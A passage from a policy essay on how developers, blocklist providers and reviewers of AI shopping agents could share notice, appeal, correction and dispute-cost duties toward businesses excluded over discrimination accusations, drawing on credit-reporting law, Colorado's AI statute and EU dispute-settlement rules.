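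The link is an advantage because a customer can read the story and judge it. An agent, however, might treat both alerts as a reason to drop the guesthouse. Because Yelp relies on journalists, the quality of the procedure also depends on the newspaper. The owner has a chance to reply if the reporter calls before publishing, but a reporter who copies a post from social media may never contact the owner.

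NewsGuard, a US company whose journalists rate news websites for reliability, says it contacts publishers for comment before publishing criticism of their sites. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that NewsGuard uses nine published criteria and sells its ratings to advertisers, consumers and AI developers. NewsGuard's practice shows that a commercial list can include a right of reply, at least for news sites, most of which have someone whose job is to answer questions.

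A right of reply may not end a dispute. NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, 20 points out of 100. According to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), a Newsmax spokesman said NewsGuard was founded to target conservative media and deny them advertising revenue. NewsGuard describes its analysis as apolitical. A disagreement about motives and standards is much harder to resolve than one about whether a guesthouse turned someone away on 4 June.

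The UN human rights office's database of businesses involved in Israeli settlements has a slower procedure. The UN Human Rights Council asked for the database in 2016. In early 2018 the office was considering 206 businesses and had contacted 64 of them. It published 112 names in February 2020 and removed 15 in June 2023. In September 2025 it removed another seven and added 68, which brought the total to 158.

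The 22 removals are a poor measure of how many listings were wrong, because a business that was correctly listed can be removed after it ends the activity that put it there. The dates are more informative, because a business that ended its involvement just after the first list appeared could have waited 40 months for the first removals. At the guesthouse's rate of loss, that wait would cost $120,000. A list that agents consult every day needs a way to remove individual businesses between editions.

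### Lists that tell others whom to avoid

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* is a precedent for placing a duty on whoever organises an exclusion. Member firms had been willing to do business with two Texas dealers until the Exchange ordered the firms to cut their lines to them. The US Supreme Court expected the Exchange, not each firm, to give the dealers notice and a hearing. Justice Goldberg's opinion added that such procedures bring out the facts and therefore often prevent mistakes.

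Most list providers don't require developers to avoid the businesses they list. A developer can subscribe to a blocklist and use it only to warn travellers, or ignore half its entries. But a provider would be much more like the Exchange if it let developers advertise a "discrimination-free" badge only when their agents dropped every listed business.

The Supreme Court limited *Silver* in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. It expelled Pacific, one of its members, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. An appeals court held that the lack of procedure made the expulsion automatically illegal under antitrust law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In *Silver*, the Exchange had claimed that its legal duty to regulate itself excused conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law, and fair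 procedure was a condition of that excuse. Northwest didn't need such an excuse, so its failure to hold a hearing didn't by itself show an antitrust violation. For the expulsion to be automatically illegal, Pacific had to show at least that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something businesses needed to compete.

The guesthouse would struggle to show this, because it still gets most of its bookings and another provider can publish a competing list. Under *Northwest*, a US court would therefore be unlikely to find a list provider liable just for not giving the owner a hearing.

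### Whether volunteer lists would close or move abroad

A duty that a data company can easily afford could force three volunteers to shut down their list. Suppose they list 500 businesses. Sending each business a copy of the accusation and reading its reply might take ten minutes, or 83 hours in total, which is tedious but possible. Investigating every case at $200 apiece would cost $100,000. The volunteers could reasonably agree to send notices and mark an entry as disputed when the business owner replies with evidence, even if they can't afford to find out who is right.

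Lawsuits are a greater danger to them than emails. In 2006, the email marketing company e360 Insight sued the Spamhaus Project in Illinois for listing it as a source of spam. Spamhaus was based in Britain and stopped defending the case because it didn't accept that the US court had authority over it. The court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court threw out that award, and in 2011 it cut a later, smaller award to $3 because e360 hadn't properly proved its losses. Spamhaus kept publishing, but a group with fewer resources might have given up after the first judgment.

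The case also shows how hard it is to enforce a duty against a list provider in another country. It would be easier to place a condition on the companies that use the list. The EU's ESG rules do something like this. According to The Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026* (2026), since 2 November 2026 third parties may publish or distribute ESG ratings only if the provider has applied for approval or registration, or is in ESMA's public register. A similar rule could bar agent developers from excluding businesses by default because of a list that offers no notice or chance to reply. Volunteers abroad could still publish their list, and travellers could still choose to follow it, but it would no longer affect people who had never heard of it.

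The developer might respond by copying the names into its own list. It would then be the list provider and owe the notices itself, which is reasonable as long as the rule is clear on this point.

Closing a list can also cause trouble. Some operators of email blocklists shut them down by marking every address on the internet as a source of spam, which made servers still using the lists reject legitimate mail. RFC 6471 therefore requires every list to leave out one particular test address, so that a server that finds it listed can tell something has gone wrong. An abandoned discrimination list would probably fail less visibly, because the old names would stay on it, agents would keep avoiding those businesses, and nobody would answer the owners' letters. A developer should stop using a list when its provider stops answering, even if the website still works.

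### Whether publishing a list is protected speech

In the United States, a list provider could argue that the First Amendment protects its opinions about businesses and that the government can't make it publish what those businesses say. This argument would have some support from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A law that made a list provider publish the guesthouse's reply next to its entry could be struck down too. Requiring the provider to email the owner privately would interfere less with what it publishes but would still compel speech, and a compulsory wait before publication would delay the provider's own speech.

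The argument is stronger for an opinion than for a false statement of fact. "This guesthouse doesn't do enough to make Black guests feel welcome" is mostly a judgement. "The front desk refused a guest on 4 June because she was Black" is a factual claim, and the owner might be able to sue for defamation if it is false. Many lists mix the two, for example by turning several alleged incidents into a score.

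Recent disputes with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show why list providers are wary of giving officials more power over them. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* reports that in May 2025 the FTC began investigating NewsGuard and 16 other groups, which it accused of conspiring to boycott conservative and independent media. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, alleging that the agency was using its power to censor speech. The FTC called NewsGuard's allegations "untethered from both law and fact". It withdrew its demand for documents in April.

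*DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October about the harm the company had suffered from the investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry. NewsGuard claims that the FTC would not let a $13 billion merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG proceed unless the merged company agreed not to use NewsGuard's services.

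Media Matters, a left-leaning group that criticises conservative media, had more success in a similar case. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports that Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand for the group's records that August and found signs of "retaliatory animus". Media Matters' president writes in The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC later settled and withdrew the demand.

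These cases concern investigations, so they don't show that a duty to hear the businesses on a list would be unconstitutional, but they do suggest keeping it narrow. A regulator wouldn't need a provider's customer list or internal emails to check that it sends notices and answers replies, and wouldn't need to decide whether its ratings are fair. The NewsGuard dispute is also relevant to rules for developers, because a government that can tell companies which lists to use can punish a provider whose list it dislikes. A rule that applied equally to every list, whatever its politics, would be safer than one that let officials approve lists one by one.

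Even without a law, developers could choose to buy only from providers that give notice and consider replies, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. They may not bother, since the guesthouse isn't their customer and a list from such a provider may cost more.

### When users blame the list

If the list provider owes notice and appeal, a developer can easily answer every complaint by telling the business owner to write to the provider. Sometimes that is right, but sometimes the list is accurate and the developer has used it badly.

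Truthdig reports that NewsGuard gave MS NOW 49.5 points and Fox News 69.5. An AI developer that set its cut-off at 50 would exclude MS NOW by half a point, while one that set it at 45 would include both. NewsGuard can explain why it gave MS NOW 49.5 points, but not why a developer chose 50 as its cut-off. If NewsGuard changed the score to suit one developer's cut-off, it would mislead everyone else who uses the score.

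A discrimination list could cause the same problem without any scores. Suppose the provider's entry for the guesthouse is "one complaint, received in March, which the owner disputes". The entry is accurate, so the owner has no grounds to appeal to the provider. The agents drop the guesthouse because the developer told them to avoid any lodging with an entry, disputed or not. The provider could warn that an unproven complaint isn't enough reason to exclude a business, but it can't make the developer follow that advice. The owner objects to the developer's rule, and only the developer can answer that objection.

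## Dividing notice, appeal and correction among the three

The list provider should answer complaints that an entry is false, and the developer should answer complaints that it gives too much weight to a true entry. US credit reporting law, the fullest existing model of a divided duty, has long assigned these two kinds of complaint to different companies.

### How the Fair Credit Reporting Act divides the work

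The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 imposes duties on three kinds of company. A consumer reporting agency, such as Equifax, compiles files on people. Banks, phone companies and others supply the data in those files. Lenders, landlords and employers use the reports to make decisions.

Suppose a lender refuses Maria a car loan partly because her credit report shows an unpaid phone bill that she never owed. The lender must send her an adverse action notice even though the report was only part of the reason, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*. The notice must give the credit reporting agency's name, address and telephone number, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 1681m*. The lender must also tell Maria that the agency didn't make the decision, and that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute its contents. The lender doesn't have to find out whether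 she owed the money, so it can send thousands of these notices from a template.

Maria then writes to the agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge, unless it finds the dispute frivolous. It normally has 30 days, plus up to 15 more if Maria sends further relevant information during that time. The agency has to pass her evidence to the phone company, which must check its records and report back. If the bill turns out to be wrong, or nobody can verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. It then has five business days to send Maria the result and a revised report.

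The Act also requires the phone company to report the mistake to the other nationwide agencies it sent the wrong data to. Maria can ask the agency to notify anyone who received her report in the past six months, or two years if they were considering her for a job. The lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan, though, so she may have to apply again.

Under this division, each company mostly has to provide what it already knows. This avoids the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the lender refused the loan but couldn't explain the score behind the refusal. In the guesthouse example, the developer would correspond to the lender, the list provider to the credit agency, and the guest who complained, or the newspaper that reported the complaint, to the phone company.

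The last of these comparisons is the weakest. A phone company can look up an account, but a guest asked whether the front desk really turned her away will nearly always say yes, true or not, so the list provider would have to examine the owner's evidence itself. The Act's rule on unverifiable data also needs changing, because many true accusations of discrimination rest on one person's word against another's. A provider that investigates and still can't tell who is right could keep the entry and mark it as disputed, but one that never investigates should have to delete it.

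Thirty days is also a long time for a business that agents are avoiding. The guesthouse would lose $3,000 in profit while it waited, or $4,500 if the provider took the full 45 days.

### Why the Act leaves out companies

The Act defines a consumer as an individual, and covers reports that help others decide whether to give someone personal credit, insurance or a job. Congress wanted agencies to respect people's privacy as well as to be fair, and a company has no private life to protect. A guesthouse that is a company therefore has no rights under the Act. An owner who trades under their own name probably has no rights over a report on how the front desk treats guests either, because it has little to do with the owner's personal credit.

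Inaccurate files can harm businesses too. Dun & Bradstreet sells credit reports on businesses, which suppliers and lenders use to decide whom to deal with. In January 2022 the FTC alleged that many businesses had complained of costly errors and that the company had no clear, consistent and reliable way for them to correct those errors. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the FTC also alleged that Dun & Bradstreet didn't reveal who had supplied the payment data in a report, and didn't pass the business's own information back to that supplier. A business could therefore dispute a debt without knowing which creditor had reported it, and without that creditor seeing its response.

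Because the Act didn't apply, the FTC charged Dun & Bradstreet with deceptive and unfair practices. The 2022 order gave businesses much of what Maria gets. When a business reports an error, Dun & Bradstreet must delete the information or reinvestigate it, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Order Against Leading Provider of Business Credit Reports*. The company must also meet set deadlines, tell businesses the results, give them free access to the revised information and not restore deleted items, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles.

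The order shows that a reinvestigation procedure can be written for businesses as well as for people. But it was a settlement with one company, so it gives businesses no general right to a reinvestigation. Dun & Bradstreet later agreed to pay $5.7 million over alleged violations of the order. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company misled customers about renewals and about whether paid products would improve their scores. Those allegations are little evidence of how well or badly the company now fixes errors.

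The FTC might have a harder case against a provider of discrimination lists than against Dun & Bradstreet, which sold products to the businesses it reported on and allegedly misled them about the benefits. A campaign group that never deals with the guesthouse hasn't misled it about anything, so the FTC would have to show that ignoring its complaint was unfair.

### What Colorado's AI law now requires

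Colorado's 2024 AI law split duties differently, between developers, which create AI systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers' other duties included assessing a system's impact, telling people about it beforehand and explaining its decisions afterwards, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

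In May 2026, before that law took effect, Colorado replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessment, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. It still divides duties between developers and deployers.

Under the new law, the developer owes deployers documents on what the system is for, its known limitations and how to review its output. The deployer deals with the person affected. If the system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. On request, it must also explain how to correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look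 at the primary evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. Under detailed rules Colorado adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the statute, and it is unclear when enforcement will begin. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order prevents enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's challenge. The FTC has also suggested that federal law may override parts of the statute.

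The law would not help the guesthouse in any case. It protects individuals, covers only certain areas such as jobs, housing and lending, and excludes product recommendations and search. The right to correction also excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so even if the law covered the guesthouse, the owner might be able to correct the date of an incident but not the "avoid" grade based on it.

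Colorado's law is still a useful comparison because it gives the appeal to a different party. Maria disputes a fact, so under the Fair Credit Reporting Act she goes to the agency that holds the file. Someone who asks for human review in Colorado is disputing the decision, and the deployer hears the appeal. The guesthouse needs to be able to dispute both the facts and the decision.

### Who would do what in cases A to D

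If these duties were divided, the company whose agents avoid the guesthouse would notify the owner. Whoever holds the evidence would normally investigate the facts, and whoever set the rule would answer complaints about it. Everyone who uses the allegation would have to apply any correction to it.

| Case | Who sends notice | Who hears the appeal | Who can reverse the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
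| A: principals' own choices | The developer for households, large principals for themselves | Nobody for households, large principals for themselves | Each principal |
| B: developer's default rule | The developer | The developer on its rule, an outside reviewer on the facts | The developer |
| C: blocklist | The list provider before listing, the developer once its agents avoid the guesthouse | The list provider on the facts, the developer on how it uses the list | The list provider for the entry, the developer for its own agents |
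| D: model influenced by an old story | The developer, when the owner asks | An outside reviewer, if the developer keeps using a disputed story | The developer, in part |

In case A, the developer can pass the owner's reply to households, but only large principals such as the university would have to answer it.

In case B, the developer can answer the simpler questions from its records, such as whether it has confused two guesthouses with similar names or whether the accusation is still open. If the owner says the accusation is false, the developer should send the file to an outside reviewer and apply the reviewer's decision, because the developer may earn commission from the guesthouse's rivals.

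Case C is the closest to credit reporting. The developer's notice could read: "Our agents have excluded your business since 1 June because this provider lists you for racial discrimination. The provider holds the complaint, and you can dispute it with them at the address below. If you think an entry like yours shouldn't lead us to exclude a business, you can write to us."

It is harder to decide whether avoidance should stop during an appeal. An October 2026 draft of Colorado's rules would have made companies pause an unfavourable outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). That is sensible for a rejected job applicant, but a pause for a guesthouse puts travellers at risk. Suppose that 100 lodgings are on a list, 85 of them guilty, and that all 100 appeal and get a 30-day pause. The 15 innocent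 ones save $3,000 each, or $45,000 in total, while the 85 guilty ones turn away two people each, or 170 in total. The pause therefore saves innocent owners about $265 for each person refused a room, which is too little to justify it. It would be better to keep the review short, and to pause the avoidance before the review ends only for an owner with strong evidence, such as an invoice showing that the guesthouse was closed that night.

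### When there is no list and no decision

The credit reporting model fails at its first step in case D. The lender knows that it refused Maria, but if a model ranks the guesthouse lower because of an old story, the developer hasn't refused anyone, so it has no decision to notify the owner about. The owner has to start the process by asking the developer to compare searches with and without the story.

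If the story makes no difference, the developer should say so and give the figures. If it makes a large difference, the developer must either let it keep its effect or remove it from what the model reads. Either choice is a decision that puts the guesthouse in much the same position as in case B, so the developer owes it a reason and a way to contest the facts. A developer could avoid that duty by never running the test, so the test should be compulsory when an owner makes a reasonable request.

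The test shows only that the story matters, so somebody still has to decide what to do about it. The decision is easy if the newspaper has withdrawn its report or a court has cleared the guesthouse. The developer can then remove the story or make sure the model receives the correction with it. If nobody has investigated the accusation, an outside reviewer should. The newspaper could help, but it wrote the story for its readers and never agreed to check facts for a software company.

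Other stories are true but old. Suppose the front desk did turn away a guest in 2014, and the guesthouse has since changed hands. The story contains no error to correct, and the owner's complaint is about how long it should count. The developer should settle that with one policy for all lodgings, because judging each appeal separately would favor owners who write persuasive letters.

A fix may also stop working when the model changes. The agent's builder may not know about the change if another company supplies the model. Colorado's new law usefully requires developers to tell deployers about updates likely to have a material effect on a system's output, including changes to model parameters and default settings. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required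 companies in the middle of the chain to pass the original developer's documents on to their customers.

If a similar rule applied to shopping agents, the builder could repeat its tests after each important update. Retesting 300 past complaints with 200 runs each would take 60,000 searches, so the builder might first test 30 of the guesthouses and continue only if some did worse than before. Sometimes it will find no cause, especially if the model learned the story in training. The owner should still get that answer, because it at least saves them from appealing to a newspaper or list provider that had nothing to do with the loss.

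### Where a correction can get lost

Winning an appeal is only the start of a correction. Suppose the guesthouse is on a blocklist for allegedly turning away a Black guest on 4 June. The owner proves it was closed for repairs that night, and the blocklist provider deletes the entry on 10 July. The 50 bookings the guesthouse loses each month would have come from the agents of ten developers, five from each.

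Five of the developers check the current list whenever an agent searches. Their agents start suggesting the guesthouse again almost at once, and it regains 25 bookings a month.

Two developers download the whole list on the first of each month, so their agents keep avoiding the guesthouse until 1 August, which costs the guesthouse about $440 in profit. Developers that use a monthly copy could avoid this delay if the provider sent them each deletion separately.

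The eighth developer also uses a second list, whose provider copied the entry in June. The first provider may not know about the copy, and even if it does, it can't delete another company's entry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the supplier of wrong data to tell the other agencies that received it. For this to work here, the first provider has to record who takes its entries, and the second has to record where its entries came from. Neither is likely for a free list that anyone can download.

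The ninth developer saves time by storing copies of web pages, including a travel site's article on lodgings to avoid that quotes the blocklist. Deleting the blocklist entry changes neither the article nor the stored copy. If the site corrects its article, the agents may still read the old version until the developer replaces the stored copy.

The tenth developer's agents keep notes on what each traveller likes. In June, some of them read the list and stored the note "avoid this guesthouse, discriminates". They didn't record that the note came from the list, so they have no reason to check the list again. The developer could search its users' notes for the guesthouse's name, but that would mean going through private information, and it might delete an instruction from a traveller who had independently decided to avoid the guesthouse.

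By August, 35 of the 50 bookings are back. The missing 15 still cost the guesthouse $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, even though its owner won the appeal completely.

Giving every entry a reference number, and keeping that number in each copy, article and note, would prevent much of this loss. An agent that stores "avoid this guesthouse" would store the number too, and check whether the entry still exists before relying on the note. The developer could find the affected notes by searching for the number, without reading anything else about the traveller. If the traveller gave the instruction personally, the agent could mention the correction and ask whether they still want to avoid the guesthouse.

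The entry may also come back if the provider's software scans old newspapers in September and finds the same story about the guesthouse. The Dun & Bradstreet order forbids this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows it only if the supplier certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and the agency must then tell the consumer. A list provider that erased every trace of the old entry couldn't follow either rule, so it should keep a private record of what it deleted and why.

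The provider also cannot retract what a model has already learned. If a company trained a model in July on pages that quoted the entry, the guesthouse could be in case D a year later. A public correction might help future models, but it would also repeat the accusation to people who had never heard it, so the owner should decide whether to publish one. Either way, each developer should run a few searches after applying the correction and confirm to the owner that its agents propose the guesthouse again.

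### Whether each company would blame the next

If the guesthouse's owner has to write to several companies, each may truthfully say that another is responsible, while the guesthouse keeps losing $3,000 a month.

A clear division of the work helps only if a company that receives a letter meant for another can't send it back to the owner. It should have to forward the letter within, say, two working days and tell the owner which company now has it. If the list provider hasn't answered after 30 days, developers should stop using the entry to exclude the guesthouse. To follow that rule, a developer only has to check the date, not decide who is right.

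One company also has to remain answerable for the result. Under the October draft of Colorado's rules, an employer that hires from a shortlist made by a staffing firm's AI tool would be responsible for complying with the law, though it could pay the firm to help. Similarly, the developer should remain answerable to the guesthouse for what its agents do, even when a list provider investigates the facts. Otherwise the developer could choose the cheapest list and leave owners to deal with a provider that never replies.

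Under this rule, developers may drop small lists that are accurate but slow to answer, and travellers would then lose some true warnings. The deadline should therefore be realistic for volunteers, but the developer should not be allowed to ignore it.

### One address for complaints

It would be simpler for the owner to write to one office that investigated every accusation and told all the developers what to do. Nobody could pass the letter on, and one $200 investigation would replace several.

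But such an office would have great power over reputations. Suppose that any reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of appeals from innocent owners. With a single office, an innocent guesthouse has a 10 percent chance of losing all 50 of its monthly bookings. If ten reviewers each controlled five bookings, the guesthouse would still lose five a month on average, but it would be very unlikely to lose all 50. It could probably survive losing five bookings, or $300 a month in profit, but might not survive losing all 50, or $3,000. The advantage shrinks if all ten reviewers rely on the same newspaper story.

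A single office would also attract pressure, because a government that wanted to protect a friendly business or damage a hostile one would need to influence only one set of officials. The disputes over NewsGuard and Norway's fund suggest this is a realistic worry even for bodies with far less control over who gets customers.

The owner can send a complaint to one place even if several companies must decide it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who fears identity theft can place a fraud alert with one nationwide credit bureau, which must pass it to the others. A similar method could work for shopping agents. The owner would write to any developer or list provider involved, which would forward the complaint to the rest, and each would remain responsible for its own part. If they set up a shared office to forward complaints, it should be able to track letters and deadlines but have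 no power to remove an entry or restore a business.

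## Who pays for disputes, and what small businesses can afford

Even if every complaint reaches the right company, the owner has to spend time on it and somebody has to pay the reviewer. Suppose the guesthouse's owner takes 25 hours to appeal: 6 to find out why the bookings stopped, 12 to collect records and statements from staff, and 7 to write the appeal and answer questions. If the owner's time is worth $40 an hour and the reviewer charges $100, the appeal costs

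25 × $40 + $100 = $1,100.

The guesthouse loses $3,000 in profit a month, so a successful $1,100 appeal pays for itself 11 days after the bookings return. A gift shop that loses only $60 a month would need more than 18 months to recover the same cost. If agents would have dropped the accusation within a year anyway, the shop would lose money by appealing, even if it were certain to win.

Abolishing the fee would hardly help, because the shop would still need nearly 17 months to recover the value of its owner's time. Cutting the work to two hours would reduce the cost of the appeal to $180, which the shop would recover in three months.

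### Costs before and during an appeal

An owner who gets no notice has to check whether agents are avoiding the business. Suppose the owner spends an hour a month asking several agents for suggestions and recording whether they include the business. This costs $40 a month even when nothing is wrong, and agents are so inconsistent that an hour of searches may not give a clear answer. The guesthouse might reasonably pay that to protect $3,600 a month in profit from agent bookings, but the shop would be spending $40 to guard against a loss of $60. A notice from the developer makes these checks unnecessary, so it may be worth more to the shop than a hearing it can't afford to use.

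The price of a review varies a lot. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, independent bodies settle disputes between social media platforms and their users. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, planned to charge companies around €100 a case when it was starting up in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Appeals centre to referee EU social media disputes*. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists €500 for a simple case, which takes up to two hours of professional work, and up to €1,500 for a complex one. These reviewers mostly judge whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Finding out what happened at a front desk could take longer, so the $200 assumed for investigating the guesthouse may be too low.

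For the guesthouse, waiting for a decision costs more than the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average wait of 65 days and a range of two weeks to three months. The deadline is 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page from the Czech telecoms regulator CTU. The guesthouse would lose $6,500 in 65 days and $18,000 in 180.

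### Who pays first and who bears the cost

The company that pays the reviewer may recover the money from someone else. If a developer spends $1 million a year on reviews and has a million paying users, it can add a dollar a year to each subscription. That seems fair, since travellers benefit when their agents stop acting on false accusations. The developer could instead raise the commission it charges hotels, but that would make innocent hotels pay for other hotels' disputes.

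A list provider with ten subscribers has fewer customers to share the cost of reviews. A hundred reviews at $200 each would add $2,000 to each subscriber's price, and some might switch to a cheaper provider that checks less. A charity that gives its list away can't pass the cost on.

Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board Trust, according to Ireland's media regulator (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Meta had set up the trust and given up control of its assets. The grant was meant to fund the centre until it was fully operational and could cover its costs with fees from platforms. A similar grant could start a review body for shopping agents, but someone would have to pay for the reviews once the money ran out.

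### When the business pays

The simplest rule is that whoever complains pays. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, applies it to disputes over .eu web addresses. The fee is normally €1,300 for one expert to decide a case about up to five addresses. During 2026 the organisation that manages .eu addresses is subsidising the fee, reducing it to €700.

This rule discourages trivial complaints, but it also discourages valid ones when the loss is small. A $1,300 fee would equal 13 days of the guesthouse's losses and nearly 22 months of the shop's. The rule also gives a list provider no reason to check its entries, because the businesses it wrongly lists pay to correct its mistakes.

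Making the loser pay gives a provider good reason to withdraw a weak entry before the review. But an innocent owner can also lose, especially when the evidence is one person's word against another's. Suppose an innocent shop has a 30 percent chance of losing. If the loser pays only for the $200 review, the shop's expected cost is $60, or one month's loss. If the loser also pays the other side's $5,000 legal bill, the expected cost rises to $1,560, and few small shops would take the risk.

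A refundable deposit is easier on a small business. In 2024, under Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure*, users paid €5 and got it back within 21 days of a decision in their favour. The centre said the fee prevented abuse, but it has since made disputes free. Almost anyone can spare €5, but a $500 deposit would be much harder for an owner whose bookings have just fallen, even if it were refunded after the review.

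The EU has been moving towards refunds in ordinary consumer disputes too. In a 2025 compromise on new rules, negotiators agreed to encourage refunding nominal fees to consumers who win (Council of the EU, 2025).

Small businesses don't have to find money for a fee when disputes are free to file. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, with nine times as many eligible ones in the last month as in the first. It also began covering Instagram and account suspensions during that year, so the growth doesn't show how much the price mattered. Even a dispute that is free to file can take 25 hours to prepare.

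### Fees for removal from a blocklist

Some email blocklists have charged the people they list for removal. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), also known as RFC 6471, says this practice steers "perilously close to notions of extortion". It bars blocklists from charging for removal or faster handling, and advises email administrators not to use lists that do. It allows blocklists to charge the people who use them.

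A provider that charges businesses for removal can profit from its mistakes. Suppose a discrimination list charges $500. The guesthouse would pay even if it had done nothing wrong, because five days of avoidance would cost it just as much. A provider that added 100 innocent businesses could collect $50,000. Businesses that had discriminated would pay too, and travellers would lose the warnings about them. If subscribers pay instead, false entries make the list worse, and the provider may lose customers.

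The maintainers of the UCEPROTECT blocklist opposed the rule. In *UCEPROTECT's comment on draft-irtf-asrg-bcp-blacklists-07* (2011), a mailing-list exchange, they asked to have a sentence deleted from the guide, calling it a personal opinion about how to run a list. Another participant replied that a blocklist could "educate people" without running a racket, for instance by making removal harder for those it had to list repeatedly.

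The $100 appeal fee in the example could create the same problem if it went to the list provider. The provider would earn $100 from every innocent owner who appealed, even if it then corrected the entry. The fee should go to an independent reviewer, and if the owner wins, the provider should reimburse the owner.

### When the platform pays

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, puts nearly all the cost of disputes on platforms. A platform that loses must pay all the dispute body's fees and the user's other reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the body can't charge platforms more than the process costs.

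The refund covers expenses that the user "has paid". If the same wording applied to shopping agents, the guesthouse would probably get back its $100 fee but not the value of the owner's 25 hours, and certainly not the lost bookings.

Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service* points out that platforms pay even when they win. This weakens their incentive to be accurate. Suppose two list providers each face 100 appeals at $200 a review. The careful one loses 5 and the careless one loses 40, but both pay $20,000. If each paid only for the appeals it lost, the careful provider would owe $1,000 and the careless one $8,000.

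A fee for every case can also encourage companies to give in when they are right. ADR Center charges €250 instead of €500 if a platform reverses its decision or settles before the ruling. A quick reversal may do little harm when the dispute is about a social media post, but if a list provider removed a true accusation to save €250, travellers could book a guesthouse that turns them away. A provider that pays only when it loses doesn't have this reason to withdraw an entry it can prove.

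*DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the industry association CCIA, raises concerns about forum-shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to rule in one's favour. Under Article 21, the user picks the body and the platform pays, so a body that often sides with users may attract more work. The law reduces this risk by capping fees at cost and barring any link between reviewers' pay and the outcome. A rule for shopping agents could go further and assign reviewers by rotation.

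The larger problem so far has been platforms that don't take part. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72 percent of them, it found for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also finds that limited participation and information-sharing hold the system back, and discusses stronger incentives for platforms.

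Article 21 decisions aren't binding, so even a user who wins may get nothing. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions to remove harmful content. The guesthouse's owner would gain little from a free appeal if the developer ignored the decision, which is another reason to make developers apply a reviewer's decision.

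### Shared costs and levies

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation uses a different rule for mediation, in which a neutral person helps two sides reach an agreement. Under Article 12, the platform must pay a "reasonable proportion" of the cost in each case. The mediator suggests the share after considering the merits of each side's claims, each side's conduct, and their relative size and financial strength.

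This should favour a ten-room guesthouse in a dispute with a large developer, but the owner can't know the price before starting. Full commercial mediation is expensive. The rules of the SCC (2025), an arbitration institute in Stockholm, set the mediator's fee at €16,000 and add €4,000 for administration. The two sides normally split the total equally, so the guesthouse would owe €10,000. Even a tenth of the total would be €2,000. The Regulation requires mediators to be affordable for business users, so mediation under Article 12 should cost much less.

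Mediation is also a poor way to settle an accusation of discrimination. A guesthouse and a booking site can compromise over a commission, but not over whether staff turned a guest away because of her race. Mediation might still help settle the consequences, such as how long an old but true accusation should count against the business.

A levy would spread the cost across all agent developers, whether or not anyone appealed against them. The EU charges very large platforms an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fee depends on each service's average number of monthly users, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission collected €58.2 million in 2023, which did not fully cover its costs. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting the fees for Meta and TikTok, because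 the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its method of counting users. The companies still had to pay for 2023.

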